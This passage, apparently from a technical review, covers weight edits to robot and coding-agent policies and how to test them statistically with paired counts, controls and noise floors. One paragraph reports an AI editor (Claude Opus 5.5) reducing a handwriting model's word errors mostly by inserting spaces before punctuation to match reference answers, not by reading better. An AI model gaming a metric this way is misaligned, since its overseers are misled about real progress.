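In the basket task, failures where the gripper touched the object but didn't lift it fell from 84 to 12. Failures where the robot lifted the object but left it on the table also fell, from 38 to 17, although the edit didn't target them. A better grip may explain both drops. Failures at the basket rose from 12 to 19, but many more objects reached that stage.

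The remaining two repairs failed. In one task, the robot tended to grip a can too high, so the can twisted loose when lifted. The edit lowered the approach as designed, but not by enough, and success went from 38% to 41% of 200 scenes, which could easily be chance. In the other task, the gripper pressed below a switch and jammed against its box. None of Claude's edits for this helped enough in development to reach the final test.

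The can edit made a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size. An edit can also correct a decision without making the task succeed. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* describes a gated edit for stacking three cubes that removed the wrong decision it targeted. The robot's successes rose only from 35 to 39 of 64 episodes, because the edit fixed 17 episodes but broke 13 others.

### Reversing the correction

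To test whether any disturbance could free a stuck robot, Coelho and Solowjow tried random edits of the same size, which made no consistent difference. They also ran each successful edit with its correction reversed, so that the bell unit, for example, raised the gripper instead of lowering it.

The reversed edits are a stronger test than the random ones. A random edit may change both when a unit acts and what it does, so it could fail because the unit acts at the wrong time. A reversed edit makes the unit push equally hard in the same situations, but in the opposite direction. If any push that strong were enough to free the robot, the reversed edit should have helped too.

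Instead, the reversed edit produced the fault that the original edit was written to remove. In the first 100 test scenes of the bell task, hovering failures rose from 4 with the unedited policy to 19 with the reversed edit, and successes fell from 91 to 64. In the basket task, the gripper had been closing about 3 cm short of the object, but with the reversed edit it closed about 5 cm short, and successes fell from 70 to 34 out of 100. The reversed hammer edit moved the hammer head the opposite way, and the gain disappeared. This pattern is hard to explain unless the edits work by moving the arm in the intended direction.

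The same results show that two of the detectors were less selective than the word "gated" suggests. Reversing the bell unit reduced the number of successes by 27 in 100 scenes. If the unit had acted only in scenes where the robot was about to fail, reversing it could not have turned successes into failures, so it must also act in many scenes where the robot would have pressed the bell without it. By the same reasoning, the basket unit acts in at least 36 of the 70 scenes that the unedited policy completed.

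These units probably detect a stage of the task, such as having the gripper above the bell. The evidence is direct for the basket edit, where Coelho and Solowjow replayed recorded inputs from 30 episodes and measured how much the edit changed the commands to the arm joints. The median change near an object was about 180–280 times larger than at any other stage. The unit has little effect for most of the episode, but it acts during the final approach whether or not the grasp was going to miss.

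Whether this matters depends on the correction. A gripper above a bell needs to go down anyway, which would explain why the bell edit broke only one of the 262 scenes that had been succeeding. Shifting a well-placed gripper can spoil the grasp, and the basket edit broke 37 of 342. To reduce side effects, an editor could look for activations that distinguish approaches that will miss from those that won't, but the network may not represent that difference until it is too late to correct the grasp.

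### Retreating on a timer

The weights may not be the right place for the correction. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested π0.5 on the same hammer task in the same simulator without changing its weights. At step 148, by which time most successful runs had finished, a script took control for 40 steps to move the arms back towards where they had been 120 steps earlier, then returned control to the policy.

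Letting the robot try again from an earlier position raised success by 15.3 percentage points over 972 pairs of episodes, close to the 14 points from the weight edit. The two studies ran separately, so the small difference means little. Pausing the arm, or making it repeat one fixed action, changed success by less than two points. On this task, then, retrying from an earlier position seems to work about as well as writing a specific correction into the robot's network.

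The script has the advantage of not requiring anyone to look inside the network, but it needs extra code and a suitable time limit for each task. Sheng and colleagues detected no gain from it on three other tasks. They also warn that on a real robot, retreating at the wrong moment could cause a collision. A gated unit that misfires carries a similar risk. Coelho and Solowjow's results are also from simulation.

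Sheng and colleagues found that 43.2% of failed hammer episodes succeeded when they ran the unedited policy again, because its movements are partly random. Coelho and Solowjow's edit fixed 41 of 87 failed scenes, or 47%, which would be unimpressive on its own. But rerunning a policy breaks about as many successes as it fixes failures, while the edit broke only 13 scenes. The evidence for the edit is therefore its net gain of 28 scenes.

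Training can produce a similar arrangement. *FailPatch* (2026) describes a method that keeps a robot policy frozen and trains small corrections to its internal values. The method learns the corrections from successful demonstrations, and learns when to apply them from recordings of the policy at work. It doesn't need anyone to supply the correct action for each failure, but it needs a vision-language model to mark where each failure began.

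### A coding agent that kept reading

The same method works on agents that type commands instead of moving arms. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-4-31B as an agent that repairs security flaws in software. In 73 of 88 unsolved training episodes, the agent kept printing and searching code and never edited a file.

A language-model editor fitted a detector for this state to the input of one of the model's last layers of hidden units, and rewrote four of the units in that layer (64,512 weights in total). When the detector fires, these units push the agent's next command from `sed -n`, which prints lines of a file, towards `sed -i`, which changes them. The two commands begin almost identically, so pushing the agent towards a different letter is enough to make it edit the file instead of reading it.

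The share of commands that edited code doubled, as intended. The success rate on 200 new repair tasks rose by 14.2 percentage points, from 45.5% to 59.7%. Reinforcement learning on the same training tasks raised it by 12 points.

Improving the software around the model, with its weights unchanged, raised success by 32.2 points. The new software included clearer instructions and a more reliable editing tool. It also interrupted the agent after three repeated commands and let it start again with a note about what it had learned. Because the new software changed several things at once, its overall gain can't be fairly compared with the gain from an edit aimed at one decision. A closer comparison is the share of episodes that ran out of steps or time before the agent submitted a repair. This fell from 45% to 30% with the weight edit, and to 0.5% with the new software. Software can count repeated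 commands exactly and clear the agent's history, while the four units can only make one kind of next command more likely.

Lbath and colleagues also edited a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. One change kept it from stopping as soon as it had reproduced a crash, and another used 14 hidden units to make it discard its changes after a failed build. The model worked for longer, but 78% of its episodes hit the step limit, and its success rate rose by only 7 points. The larger model had often identified the right repair before it got stuck, so making it more likely to edit the code was enough. Most of the smaller model's failed attempts left the security flaw in place, and a few hidden units are unlikely to supply the knowledge needed to fix it.

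## Copying the effect of a better instruction into the weights

A robot policy sometimes fails under one instruction but succeeds under another that means the same thing. It already has the skill, so the editor doesn't have to work out the right correction. They can record the network's activations under the instruction that works, then change the weights so that the failing instruction produces similar activations. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj call this closed-form instruction distillation, because a formula computes the weight change directly from the recorded activations.

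They used a version of π0.5 that had learned by imitating demonstrations, none of which came from the 16 simulated tasks in the study.

### A cube released too early

When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot went for the cube first in 63 of 64 episodes, but it usually lifted the cube a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl. It completed the task in only nine episodes. When the cube did reach the bowl first, the robot usually went on to finish, so it could do both steps.

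To locate the fault, Abbas and Seraj took 21 recorded moments at which the robot was about to release the cube too early. They ran each one through the network again with the same images, robot position and random noise, changing only the instruction. When they used another name for the cube, the robot still let go in all 21 cases. Moving the phrase "in the bowl" next to the cube's name in the instruction reduced the releases to between one and three.

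They concluded that the policy applies "in the bowl" only to the banana, so while holding the cube it treats the banana as the object that belongs in the bowl. Rewording the instruction as "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl" raised success from 3 to 22 of 32 practice episodes, with no change to the weights.

### Keys and values

In π0.5, a language part processes the camera images and the instruction together before the action expert produces movements. The edit changes one weight matrix, W, in each of 17 of the language part's 18 layers. Each W takes the activations of 16,384 hidden units and produces 2,048 numbers.

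The network's input is a sequence of positions, each holding a piece of text, part of the robot's state or a patch of an image. A key is the list of activations that enter W at one position under the unclear instruction, averaged over six of the recorded releases. The matching value is what the layer adds at that position under the clear instruction minus what it adds under the unclear one. Each layer has 72 such pairs, 32 for image patches and 40 for the robot's state and the text that both prompts share.

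If the keys are the rows of a table K and the values are the rows of V, the change to the weights is

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. When λ is close to zero, this is the smallest change to W that makes each key produce its value.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and there is one key, k = (2, 1), with value v = (5, −10). Then KKᵀ = 2² + 1² = 5. Ignoring λ, the formula divides v by 5 to get (1, −2), then multiplies that by each entry of k, so the rows of ΔW are (2, −4) and (1, −2).

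| Activations entering the layer | Change in its output |
|---|---|
| (2, 1), the key | (5, −10) |
| (1, 1) | (3, −6) |
| (1, −2), at right angles to the key | (0, 0) |

The activations (1, 1) were not used in the calculation, but they receive 60% of the correction because they partly resemble the key. Unlike a gated unit, this update does not switch off below a threshold. Its side effects depend on how closely the activations in other situations resemble the keys.

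Abbas and Seraj set λ to a thousandth of the average squared length of the keys, which would reduce the correction in this example by only 0.1%. λ matters more when two nearly identical keys have different values. Suppose the key (1, 0) should produce 0 and the key (1, 0.01) should produce 1. Matching both values exactly requires weights of 0 and 100. With λ, the weights are about 0.5 and 4.8, and both keys produce roughly 0.5. This fits the two keys less accurately, but the much smaller weights change the outputs for other inputs less.

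The formula comes from work on changing facts stored in language models. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used a version of it to insert 10,000 facts into one model, which then recalled 96.7% of them. They had to find their values by gradient descent, whereas here the values can be taken directly from a robot that succeeds under another wording. Their version also has a term that protects what the layer already does with ordinary inputs, while λ is cruder and discourages all large changes equally.

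Such copying also has some theoretical support. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved that a simple change to a layer's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of part of a prompt. But the required change differs between positions in the text, so a permanent edit has to compromise between these changes. In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025), Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues computed such compromises for a small language model. The edited model added numbers as accurately without the instruction as the original did with it, but it named capital cities correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the original with the instruction.

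### Results on new starts

Before running the edited robot, Abbas and Seraj replayed recorded decisions through the new weights. The edit removed all 21 early releases. It preserved nine decisions in which the robot was carrying the cube correctly and 19 from the banana step. They then froze the edit and tested it on starts they had not used while making it.

| Change | Starts | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken |
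|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | 128 | 27 | 106 | 81 | 2 |
| Random directions, same size | 64 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Smaller edit | 128 | 19 | 102 | 86 | 3 |
| Edit built by the released tool | 64 | 8 | 36 | 33 | 5 |
| Clear wording, weights unchanged | 64 | 13 | 57 | 45 | 1 |

The unedited policy's score varies because rerunning it from the same start can give a different outcome, but this variation is far too small to explain the gains from the edits. The random update changed the same layers as the full edit, and by the same amount, so the gain depends on the directions the formula gives.

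The full edit succeeded on 50 of the 64 starts used to test the clear wording. It added 37 successes, about 84% of the 44 that the clear wording added. In 15 of the 81 fixed starts, the edited robot still dropped the cube on the way but recovered and finished the task.

The smaller edit uses only the 32 image keys, in nine layers. Abbas and Seraj describe it as 0.16% of the policy's size, which refers to the space needed to store it. Each layer's update is a sum of at most 32 tables, each the product of a list of 16,384 numbers and a list of 2,048. The lists for all nine layers hold 5.3 million numbers. Multiplying them out and adding the results to the weights changes 248 million stored values, or 7.4% of the policy, compared with 13.4% for the full edit. The smaller edit also loses some of the effect, succeeding on 41 of 64 new starts, while the full edit succeeded on 55 of the same 64.

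Keys from the images are enough to correct a misread instruction because image positions in this network can draw information from the instruction, so the wording affects how the network represents what the cameras see. The clear wording changes the image positions by only 2–4%, but the action expert attends heavily to them. Using only the 40 text and state keys left 13 of the 21 early releases. Two attempts to push the image positions along a direction that distinguished "cube" from "banana" removed none. That direction tracked the wording but did not affect the decision. Editors who choose features by their activations alone run into the same problem.

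The released tool automates most of the procedure. It uses a rule to select the failed decisions, replays them under both wordings, computes the smaller kind of edit and checks it on decisions it had set aside. A person still has to supply a wording that works. The researchers have run the tool on this one task, and had to change its selection rule so that it used only releases from the first carry.

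### Where the correction belongs

The clear wording changes activations all the way through the policy, so an editor could copy its effect at any stage. Abbas and Seraj used the same six recorded releases to build edits for the language part, the action expert and the action head, which is the final layer that outputs the movement. They tested all the edits on the same 64 held-out starts. The unedited policy completed five of them.

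| Location of the edit | Successes | Fixed | Broken | Gripper closes in the first batch of movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language part | 55 | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Language part and action expert | 43 | 41 | 3 | 2% |
| Action expert | 20 | 20 | 5 | 52% |
| Action head | 0 | 0 | 5 | 94% |

The last column shows the resulting failure. A robot that closes its gripper in the first batch of movements does so before its arm has reached anything. The edits were meant to keep the gripper closed around the cube, but they also closed it when it was empty.

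The one-key example helps to explain this spillover, because the correction reaches any situation whose activations resemble the key. At the action head, the edit pushed the gripper towards closing by 1.09 at the early releases and by 1.10 when the robot was reaching for the banana. The two situations were nearly the same along the directions the edit used, although the gripper should be closed in the first and open in the second. The gated head edit from the same study, which used examples of both situations, pushed by 1.46 at the early releases and by 0.15 during the reach.

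The editor also copies something different at each stage. In all six recorded decisions, the clear wording changed the final output by keeping the gripper closed, so an edit to the head can copy only that. An edit to the language part copies a different reading of the instruction, and the unchanged action expert still turns that reading into actions for each new image. This would explain why the robot opened its gripper for the banana as usual. After placing the cube, it completed the task 92% of the time.

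The action expert scales down the output of the edited layers, often to less than 5%, so its edit had to be about as large as the existing weights.

The combined edit to the language part and the action expert reproduced the clear wording's effect on the recorded decisions more closely than any other version, but it succeeded on 12 fewer starts than the language edit alone. Most of the loss came in the banana step, which the six recorded decisions didn't cover. A closer match to the recorded decisions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the robot will do. The replays did give some warning about the head edit and the action-expert edit, which wrongly closed the gripper in six and two, respectively, of seven recorded approaches to the banana.

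In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied VLA-Adapter, a robot policy that often fails when someone rewords an instruction. They replaced the reworded instruction's language activations with those from the standard wording just before the last block of the action network, and success rose from 60% to 96%. The reworded instruction's activations had usually still encoded the right task, so they concluded that the action network was too sensitive to wording and trained a new one.

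Their result is compatible with the placement experiment, because in both cases correcting what reached the action network was enough. An editor can therefore repair the language side even if the action network is partly at fault. Yin and Zhang also found 32 directions that separate reworded instructions from standard ones. Removing these directions raised success from 55% to 90% on tasks they had not used to find them, though in only 20 episodes. They used this only as a diagnosis. Projecting the directions out of the weights, as the CoinRun team did with buzzsaws, might make a policy less sensitive to rewording in general.

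### Effects on other tasks

Abbas and Seraj ran the full edit unchanged on their 15 other tasks, and two improved clearly. Out of 64 held-out starts per task, successes rose from 22 to 44 for picking up a pair of glasses and from 8 to 36 for putting the cube to the left of the bowl. The edits to the action expert and the gated edit to the head helped with neither task.

These gains count as side effects by the standards of precision used here, because the edit had another purpose and nobody predicted them. The researchers suggest that the edit strengthens a general signal that the object in the gripper is the one to carry, but they haven't tested this. It is also unclear why putting the cube to the right of the bowl stayed at 0 of 32.

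They detected no harm on the remaining 13 tasks, but each had only 16 or 32 pairs of episodes, too few to detect a moderate loss on any one task. On four of them, no harm could be detected at all because the unedited policy never succeeded. Combining the 13 tasks gives a somewhat stronger test. The unedited policy succeeded in 118 of 368 episodes and the edited one in 129, so there is no sign of a general decline. But gains on some tasks could hide a loss on another. For example, on the task of putting a butter box on a raisin box, success fell from 14 to 10 of 16, though the unedited policy succeeded only 8 times when they ran it again.

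### Moving words towards familiar ones

The word edits by Zhang and colleagues correct the reading of an instruction at an earlier point, in the table of word vectors. Their version of π0.5 had learned from demonstrations of the test tasks with standard instructions. For each word it chose to change, GPT-6 Astra computed

new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × average of the target rows

With α = 1, "cooker" became an exact copy of "stove". "Round" moved halfway towards "bowl", and "dairy" moved halfway towards the average of "cheese", "milk" and "butter".

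Three separate sessions produced this kind of edit. All three edits were tested on the same 765 held-out instructions, and the unedited policy succeeded on 86.3% of them.

| Rows changed | Success after the edit | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 89.4% | 32 | 8 |
| 20 | 88.0% | 18 | 5 |
| 65 | 92.0% | 48 | 4 |

Most of the gain from the 65-row edit came from the hardest level of rewording, where descriptions replaced the names of both objects and actions, and success rose from 104 to 136 of 174. Moving the same 65 rows equally far in random directions lowered overall success slightly, to 85.2%. Copying the target rows outright, with α = 1 for every word, reached 90.5%, and the difference from the language model's blends could be due to chance. The edit therefore helped mainly through its list of synonyms.

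A word edit cannot affect instructions that contain none of the edited words. The update from *Distilling Instructions into Weights* lacks this guarantee because it alters layers that process every input. A word edit's weakness is that it changes a word in the same way in every sentence. One of the instructions that the 65-row edit broke was "position both italian espresso makers on the cooking surface". The edit had moved "position" towards "put" and "cooking" towards "stove". Both changes seem sensible here, and nobody has tested which one caused the failure.

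A word edit would probably not have helped with the cube and the banana. The words in that instruction were familiar, and the policy failed because it attached "in the bowl" to the wrong noun.

### Changing the instruction instead

If you can control a robot's instructions, you may not need to edit its weights. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5 always turned on a stove when told to "switch on the stove", but did so only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". A language model derived 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and not using "dish", from scores for many wordings. A second model used these rules to reword each instruction once, before the robot moved. On tasks that π0.5 had trained on, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% with its weights unchanged.

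Unlike a fixed change to a word, a rewriter can take the whole sentence and the scene into account. On a related policy, π0, Watts and Cui found that adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. People can also easily read and reverse a rewritten instruction. The weight edit, however, avoids running a second model and still works when nobody can change the instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their edits with rewriting, but in the cube-and-banana task, the clear wording did at least as well as the edit that copied it.

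The effect of a copied instruction may also depend on the exact prompt it came from. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had language models write the effect of 16 worked examples into a smaller model's weights. On tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, the smaller model reached 88.5% accuracy with edits by Claude Fable 5.1, about the same as with the examples in its prompt. When the researchers phrased the same tasks as questions and answers, accuracy with the edits fell to 13%, while examples in the prompt still gave 89%. Abbas and Seraj built and tested their edit with a single unclear wording of the instruction, so it might not help with other unclear wordings.

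### The skill must already exist

Abbas and Seraj recommend editing when the network does the right thing under some input, and training when it doesn't. Their failed edits are the main evidence for this rule. The robot never picked up a flat box whose long side was wider than its open gripper. The best of ten edits turned the wrist to a usable angle in all 16 episodes, up from 9, but the robot still didn't pick up the box. A mustard bottle kept slipping from the gripper, and they found no decision to correct because nothing they recorded predicted which grasps would hold.

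This method can fail even when the robot has the skill. When told to stack a yellow block on a red one, the robot often went for a puzzle cube with a yellow face. The language part clearly distinguished the two objects, but the action expert made little use of the difference. No rewording of the instruction changed where the arm went, so there was no better internal state to copy. Three edits that strengthened that difference lowered success from 28 to 21 of 64 attempts, though the drop could be chance.

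Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across 16 editing sessions, seven of which used FastWAM, another robot policy. At the end of each session, GPT-6 Astra decided whether to keep its edit.

| Problem | Sessions | Edits kept | Success on held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions, π0.5 | 3 | 3 | 86.3% to 89.4%, 88.0% and 92.0% |
| Irrelevant text after the instruction, FastWAM | 4 | 1 | Kept edit: 48.0% to 48.7% |
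| Changed camera, background or wording, FastWAM | 3 | 0 | No clear change from the declined edits |
| Recovering from mistakes, π0.5 | 3 | 0 | No edit to test |
| New positions and tasks, π0.5 | 3 | 0 | One declined edit: 58.5% to 60.0% |

Only one edit was kept outside the three word-editing sessions, and it had no clear benefit. But one of the declined edits for irrelevant text raised success from 47.7% to 51.3%, a gain that is unlikely to be chance, so declining an edit doesn't show that the problem couldn't be fixed. The irrelevant text was labels from the test suite, and deleting them raised FastWAM's success from 48.6% to 70.0% on another set of episodes.

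Edits to other kinds of network have run into the same limit. Hennara and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 edit a small model that transcribes images of text. On English handwriting, the edit cut the share of wrong words by 40%, mostly by adding a space before each punctuation mark to match the reference answers. The share of wrong characters barely changed. The model read Arabic handwriting poorly, and no edit improved its reading, though one reduced its errors by making it transcribe more consistently the text it could already partly read.

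A suitable edit may still exist despite these failures, and Zhang and colleagues describe the distinction between removing an obstacle and adding an ability as a hypothesis. The MountainCar edits did add an ability, because a short rule was enough to provide it. Nobody has such a rule for grasping a slipping bottle, so an editor needs a network that already has the skill.

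## Measuring whether an edit did what was intended

If a robot fails before an edit and succeeds after it, the edit may have helped, or the second attempt may just have gone better. Robot policies often choose their movements partly at random, and some simulators don't repeat exactly even from the same starting conditions. A test that can separate luck from a real effect has seven steps:

1. Write down the predicted effect, including which behaviour should change, by how much, and what should stay the same.
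2. Develop the edit on practice starts, which are starting conditions set aside for trial and error.
3. Freeze the edit, then fix the number of test episodes and the pass mark.
4. Run the edited and unedited policies from the same held-out starts.
5. Count the fixed and broken episodes.
6. Repeat the test with controls, such as a random edit of the same size.
7. Run both policies on tasks that the edit wasn't meant to affect.

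Writing down an edit's expected effect on behaviour can help show whether a better score was luck. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, a Claude Opus editor tried to stop a robot from going for the puzzle cube when told to stack the yellow block. Its first edit raised successes from 12 to 16 of 32 practice episodes. The editor had predicted that the robot's opening movements would shift towards the yellow block, but they shifted no more than they do between ordinary runs. A half-strength version of the edit succeeded 11 times, and the editor submitted the unedited policy.

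Held-out starts matter because when someone tries several versions and keeps the best, part of its measured gain is luck. Sheng and colleagues tested a small trained network that takes over when a robot arm stalls, and it gained 6.9 percentage points on development episodes from four tasks but 3.9 on new starts.

### Comparing fixed with broken episodes

Episodes that end the same way under both policies give no information about which policy is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the fixed and broken ones. If the edit makes no difference overall, each of these is equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real counts, in either direction:

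p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the total number of fixed and broken episodes, m is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. With five fixed and one broken, n is 6 and m is 1. Six episodes can each be fixed or broken in 64 possible combinations, and 1 + 6 = 7 of these have at most one broken episode, so p is 2 × 7/64, or 0.22.

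Abbas and Seraj ran the same test on two gated edits by Claude Opus editors, one for the cube-and-banana task and one for stacking three cubes, using 64 held-out starts for each.

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Fixed | Broken | Sequences with at most that many broken | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, then banana | 11 | 27 | 22 | 6 | 499,178 of 268,435,456 | 0.004 |
| Stack three cubes | 35 | 39 | 17 | 13 | 313,889,477 of 1,073,741,824 | 0.585 |

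Both edits fixed a similar number of episodes, so reporting only those numbers would make both look useful. But an edit with no overall effect would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13 more than half the time. The stacking edit could still be useful, but the test was too small to tell, as an approximate 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 23.

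The p-value of 0.004 needs adjusting because it was the best result from seven editors working on seven tasks. If all seven had submitted useless edits, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 could be as high as 30%. Abbas and Seraj used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The result, 0.026, is still fairly strong evidence.

### What an average success rate hides

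Suppose an edit raises success from 40 to 50 of 100 episodes. The same increase could come from fixing ten episodes and breaking none, which gives a p-value of 0.002, or from fixing 20 and breaking ten, which gives 0.10. In the second case, a quarter of the episodes that used to succeed now fail.

Robot researchers often publish only the averages. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) worked out which claimed records would be statistically significant whatever the unpublished paired results were. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, only 19.8% of the claimed records met that standard. Many of the others may be real improvements, but nobody can tell from the published figures.

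An unchanged average can hide changes in individual episodes. Abbas and Seraj changed one weight to make their robot slightly more likely to close its gripper. Across seven tasks, it succeeded in 117 of 240 episodes both before and after the edit, but 37 episodes went from failure to success and 37 from success to failure. The edit can't be blamed for all 37 new failures, because many outcomes change even when the weights don't.

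### How often outcomes change without an edit

Abbas and Seraj measured this noise floor using reruns from their own work and a companion study. In each case, they compared two runs from the same starts and counted how many outcomes differed.

| Comparison | Pairs | Outcomes that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Same edited policy, run twice | 64 | 18 (28%) |
| Gripper edit to one weight, on four tasks that were neither trivial nor impossible | 192 | 70 (36%) |
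| Unedited policy on the butter-box task, run twice | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Unedited policy on a block-stacking task, three reruns | 64 each | 29, 33 and 37 (45–58%) |

They summarise this as about a third. The figure is rough because it mixes tasks and one of the comparisons did change a weight, but the reruns with unchanged weights were no more consistent. In the butter-box rerun, all six changes were from success to failure (p = 0.031), so an edit with the same result would have looked harmful.

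Abbas and Seraj didn't isolate the cause. The companion study found that episodes with the same seed and the same robot position could begin with different camera images and different actions. They suspect that the simulator's graphics processor doesn't repeat its calculations exactly, and that small differences grow because the robot carries out a batch of movements before looking again.

In Sheng and colleagues' simulator, all the randomness came from the policy. Three runs from the same start gave differing results for 39–60% of starts, depending on the task. When the researchers also fixed the policy's random numbers, all three runs gave the same result for each of the 100 starts tested. They kept the randomness in their main tests because a robot in use would have it too.

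Tests on physical robots are no easier to repeat. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes tests in which a real arm ran the same policy twice on the same ten object placements. In the ten pairs of runs with any successes, 40 of 100 outcomes changed between the two runs. About 44 would have changed if the placement had no influence. Repeating the placements therefore removed very little of the noise, and two sets of ten attempts had to differ by about six successes before chance became an unlikely explanation.

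### What the noise means for small gains

The smallest change that a paired test will usually detect is roughly

2.8 × √(q / n)

where q is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ and n is the number of pairs. "Usually" here means with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level. With q at 0.3, 32 pairs can detect a change of about 27 percentage points, 64 pairs about 19, and 256 pairs about 10. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 940 pairs.

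A test with less noise can detect smaller changes. When Zhang and colleagues tested their 65-row word edit on 765 instructions, only 52 outcomes differed, so they could have detected a change of less than three points. In an earlier test on 200 instructions, the same edit had fixed six and broken two (p = 0.29), too few changes to show an effect that turned out to be real.

Small gains can also disappear. In Abbas and Seraj's companion study, lowering the threshold at which the gripper closes had the largest effect, raising success at stacking blocks from 23 to 36 of 64 (p = 0.024). But in the same study, success also rose from 26 to 35 on a rerun with no edit. The one-weight gripper edit built the same threshold shift into the network, and the robot stacked the blocks 27 times out of 64 both with and without it.

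Noise can also make a pass mark unfair. The companion study accepted an edit only if it raised success and broke no more than two of 32 episodes. On that task, reruns of the unedited policy broke between 12 and 20 of 64 episodes, so even unchanged weights would nearly always have failed. Rejection under this rule is therefore weak evidence that an edit did harm. Pass-or-fail verdicts can be unstable in simpler settings too. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) re-evaluated 30 unchanged agents in small grid worlds with new random seeds, and the verdict on whether the agent had learned the task reversed for eight of them.

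Running the edited and unedited policies in the same session also helps. Over eleven sessions with identical code and starts, the success rate of Sheng and colleagues' unedited policy varied by 14.5 percentage points, more than chance would explain. An edited policy tested a week after the unedited one could differ from it by that much for reasons unrelated to the edit. Abbas and Seraj ran the unedited policy first on half of their held-out starts and the edited policy first on the other half.

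### What each control rules out

A significant result shows that the edited policy did better, but not why. Each control tests a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited rerun | The failures would often succeed on a second try | Any disturbance might help |
| Random edit of equal size | Any disturbance of that size helps | Any push at the right moment might help |
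| Reversed edit | Any push of that strength at that moment helps | A simpler method might do as well |
| Hand-coded controller | The task needs something as complicated as the edited network | How the edited network produces its result |

Rerunning episodes without the edit shows how often they get fixed or broken by chance. Sheng and colleagues' trained network rescued 63.5% of failed hammer episodes, but a plain rerun rescued 43.2%, so only about 20 points came from the intervention. The network also broke 29.1% of the episodes that had been succeeding, compared with 36.8% for a plain rerun. Without the rerun, a reader would have overestimated how many rescues the intervention caused and mistaken the breakages for harm.

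A rerun can also check the test setup. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) measures what happens when something changes partway through a robot's task. Its null control replays each episode up to that point and then changes nothing, which should reproduce the original result. Any difference measures error in the test.

A random edit is informative only if it differs from the real one in direction alone. Abbas and Seraj tried only one random edit, as did Zhang and colleagues. A single random edit might be unusually harmless or harmful, so several would be better. If the real edit acts only in certain situations, a reversed edit is a stronger control than a random one, as the bell-pressing repair showed.

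Another standard of comparison is a hand-coded controller. Kundu ran textbook controllers that did about as well as the edited networks, which is good evidence that the tasks needed no learned skill. In the hammer task, Sheng and colleagues found no detectable difference between their trained network and a script that simply moved the arm back. A small, noisy test will often miss a real difference, so this result alone doesn't show that the two are equal. Sheng and colleagues didn't call them equal, because their rule, set in advance, required a 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely within five percentage points of zero, and the results didn't meet it consistently.

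### Few changed weights can still change a lot

The effect of changing a weight depends on the size of the change, the activation it multiplies and how much the output depends on the result. Four edits to the same robot policy, with about 3.35 billion weights, show how little the number of changed weights reveals:

| Edit | Weights changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper bias | 1 | "Close" commands rose from 674 to 781 of 1,440 on recorded inputs |
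| Final output layer | 8,056 | Successes fell from 5 to 0 of 64, as the gripper closed too early |
| Language part | 450 million | Successes rose from 5 to 55 of 64 |
| Random directions | 502 million | No detectable change in success |

Two edits can make the same repair while changing different numbers of weights. When Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra fix a language model's reasoning loops, it changed 0.016% of the weights. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, made the same repair by changing an eighth as many, using a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Astra's edit also raised the model's score on a test of following instructions from 21% to 62%, although Astra had been asked to improve the model's mathematics. This side effect was welcome, but it shows that changing very few weights can change behaviour a lot.

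Even the size of an edit can be a misleading guide to its effect. Skianis and Likas found that only large updates damaged a language model with 7 billion weights, but the gripper edit changed one number slightly and still altered about 7% of the recorded commands.

### Looking for side effects

Nobody can list everything a policy does, so any measure of side effects covers only a sample of its behaviour. Sorting failures by cause, as Hilton's team did with CoinRun, can reveal harm that doesn't show in the total. It can also show why an edit didn't help. After the three-cube edit, the robot tried to close its gripper on empty air above the stack 5 times in practice episodes, down from 73, but it still couldn't place the third cube reliably.

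Failure counts miss changes that don't end in failure. After Abbas and Seraj's language edit, successful attempts to pick up the glasses took an average of 224 steps, up from 158. The edit may have slowed the robot down, or it may have let the robot succeed from harder starts, which take longer anyway. Comparing step counts only on starts where both the original and edited policies succeed would help show which explanation is right. Coelho and Solowjow did this for their basket edit and found no slowdown.

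Retention tasks are tasks that the policy could do before the edit and should still be able to do. They directly test for lost skills, but they need many episodes. If the policy fails in none of n episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After the language edit, the policy succeeded in 16 out of 16 attempts at a simple cube-and-bowl task, but it could still have a failure rate of one in six. To rule out a fault that appears once in 1,000 episodes, like the one that sent Kundu's edited car into the wall, a tester would need about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

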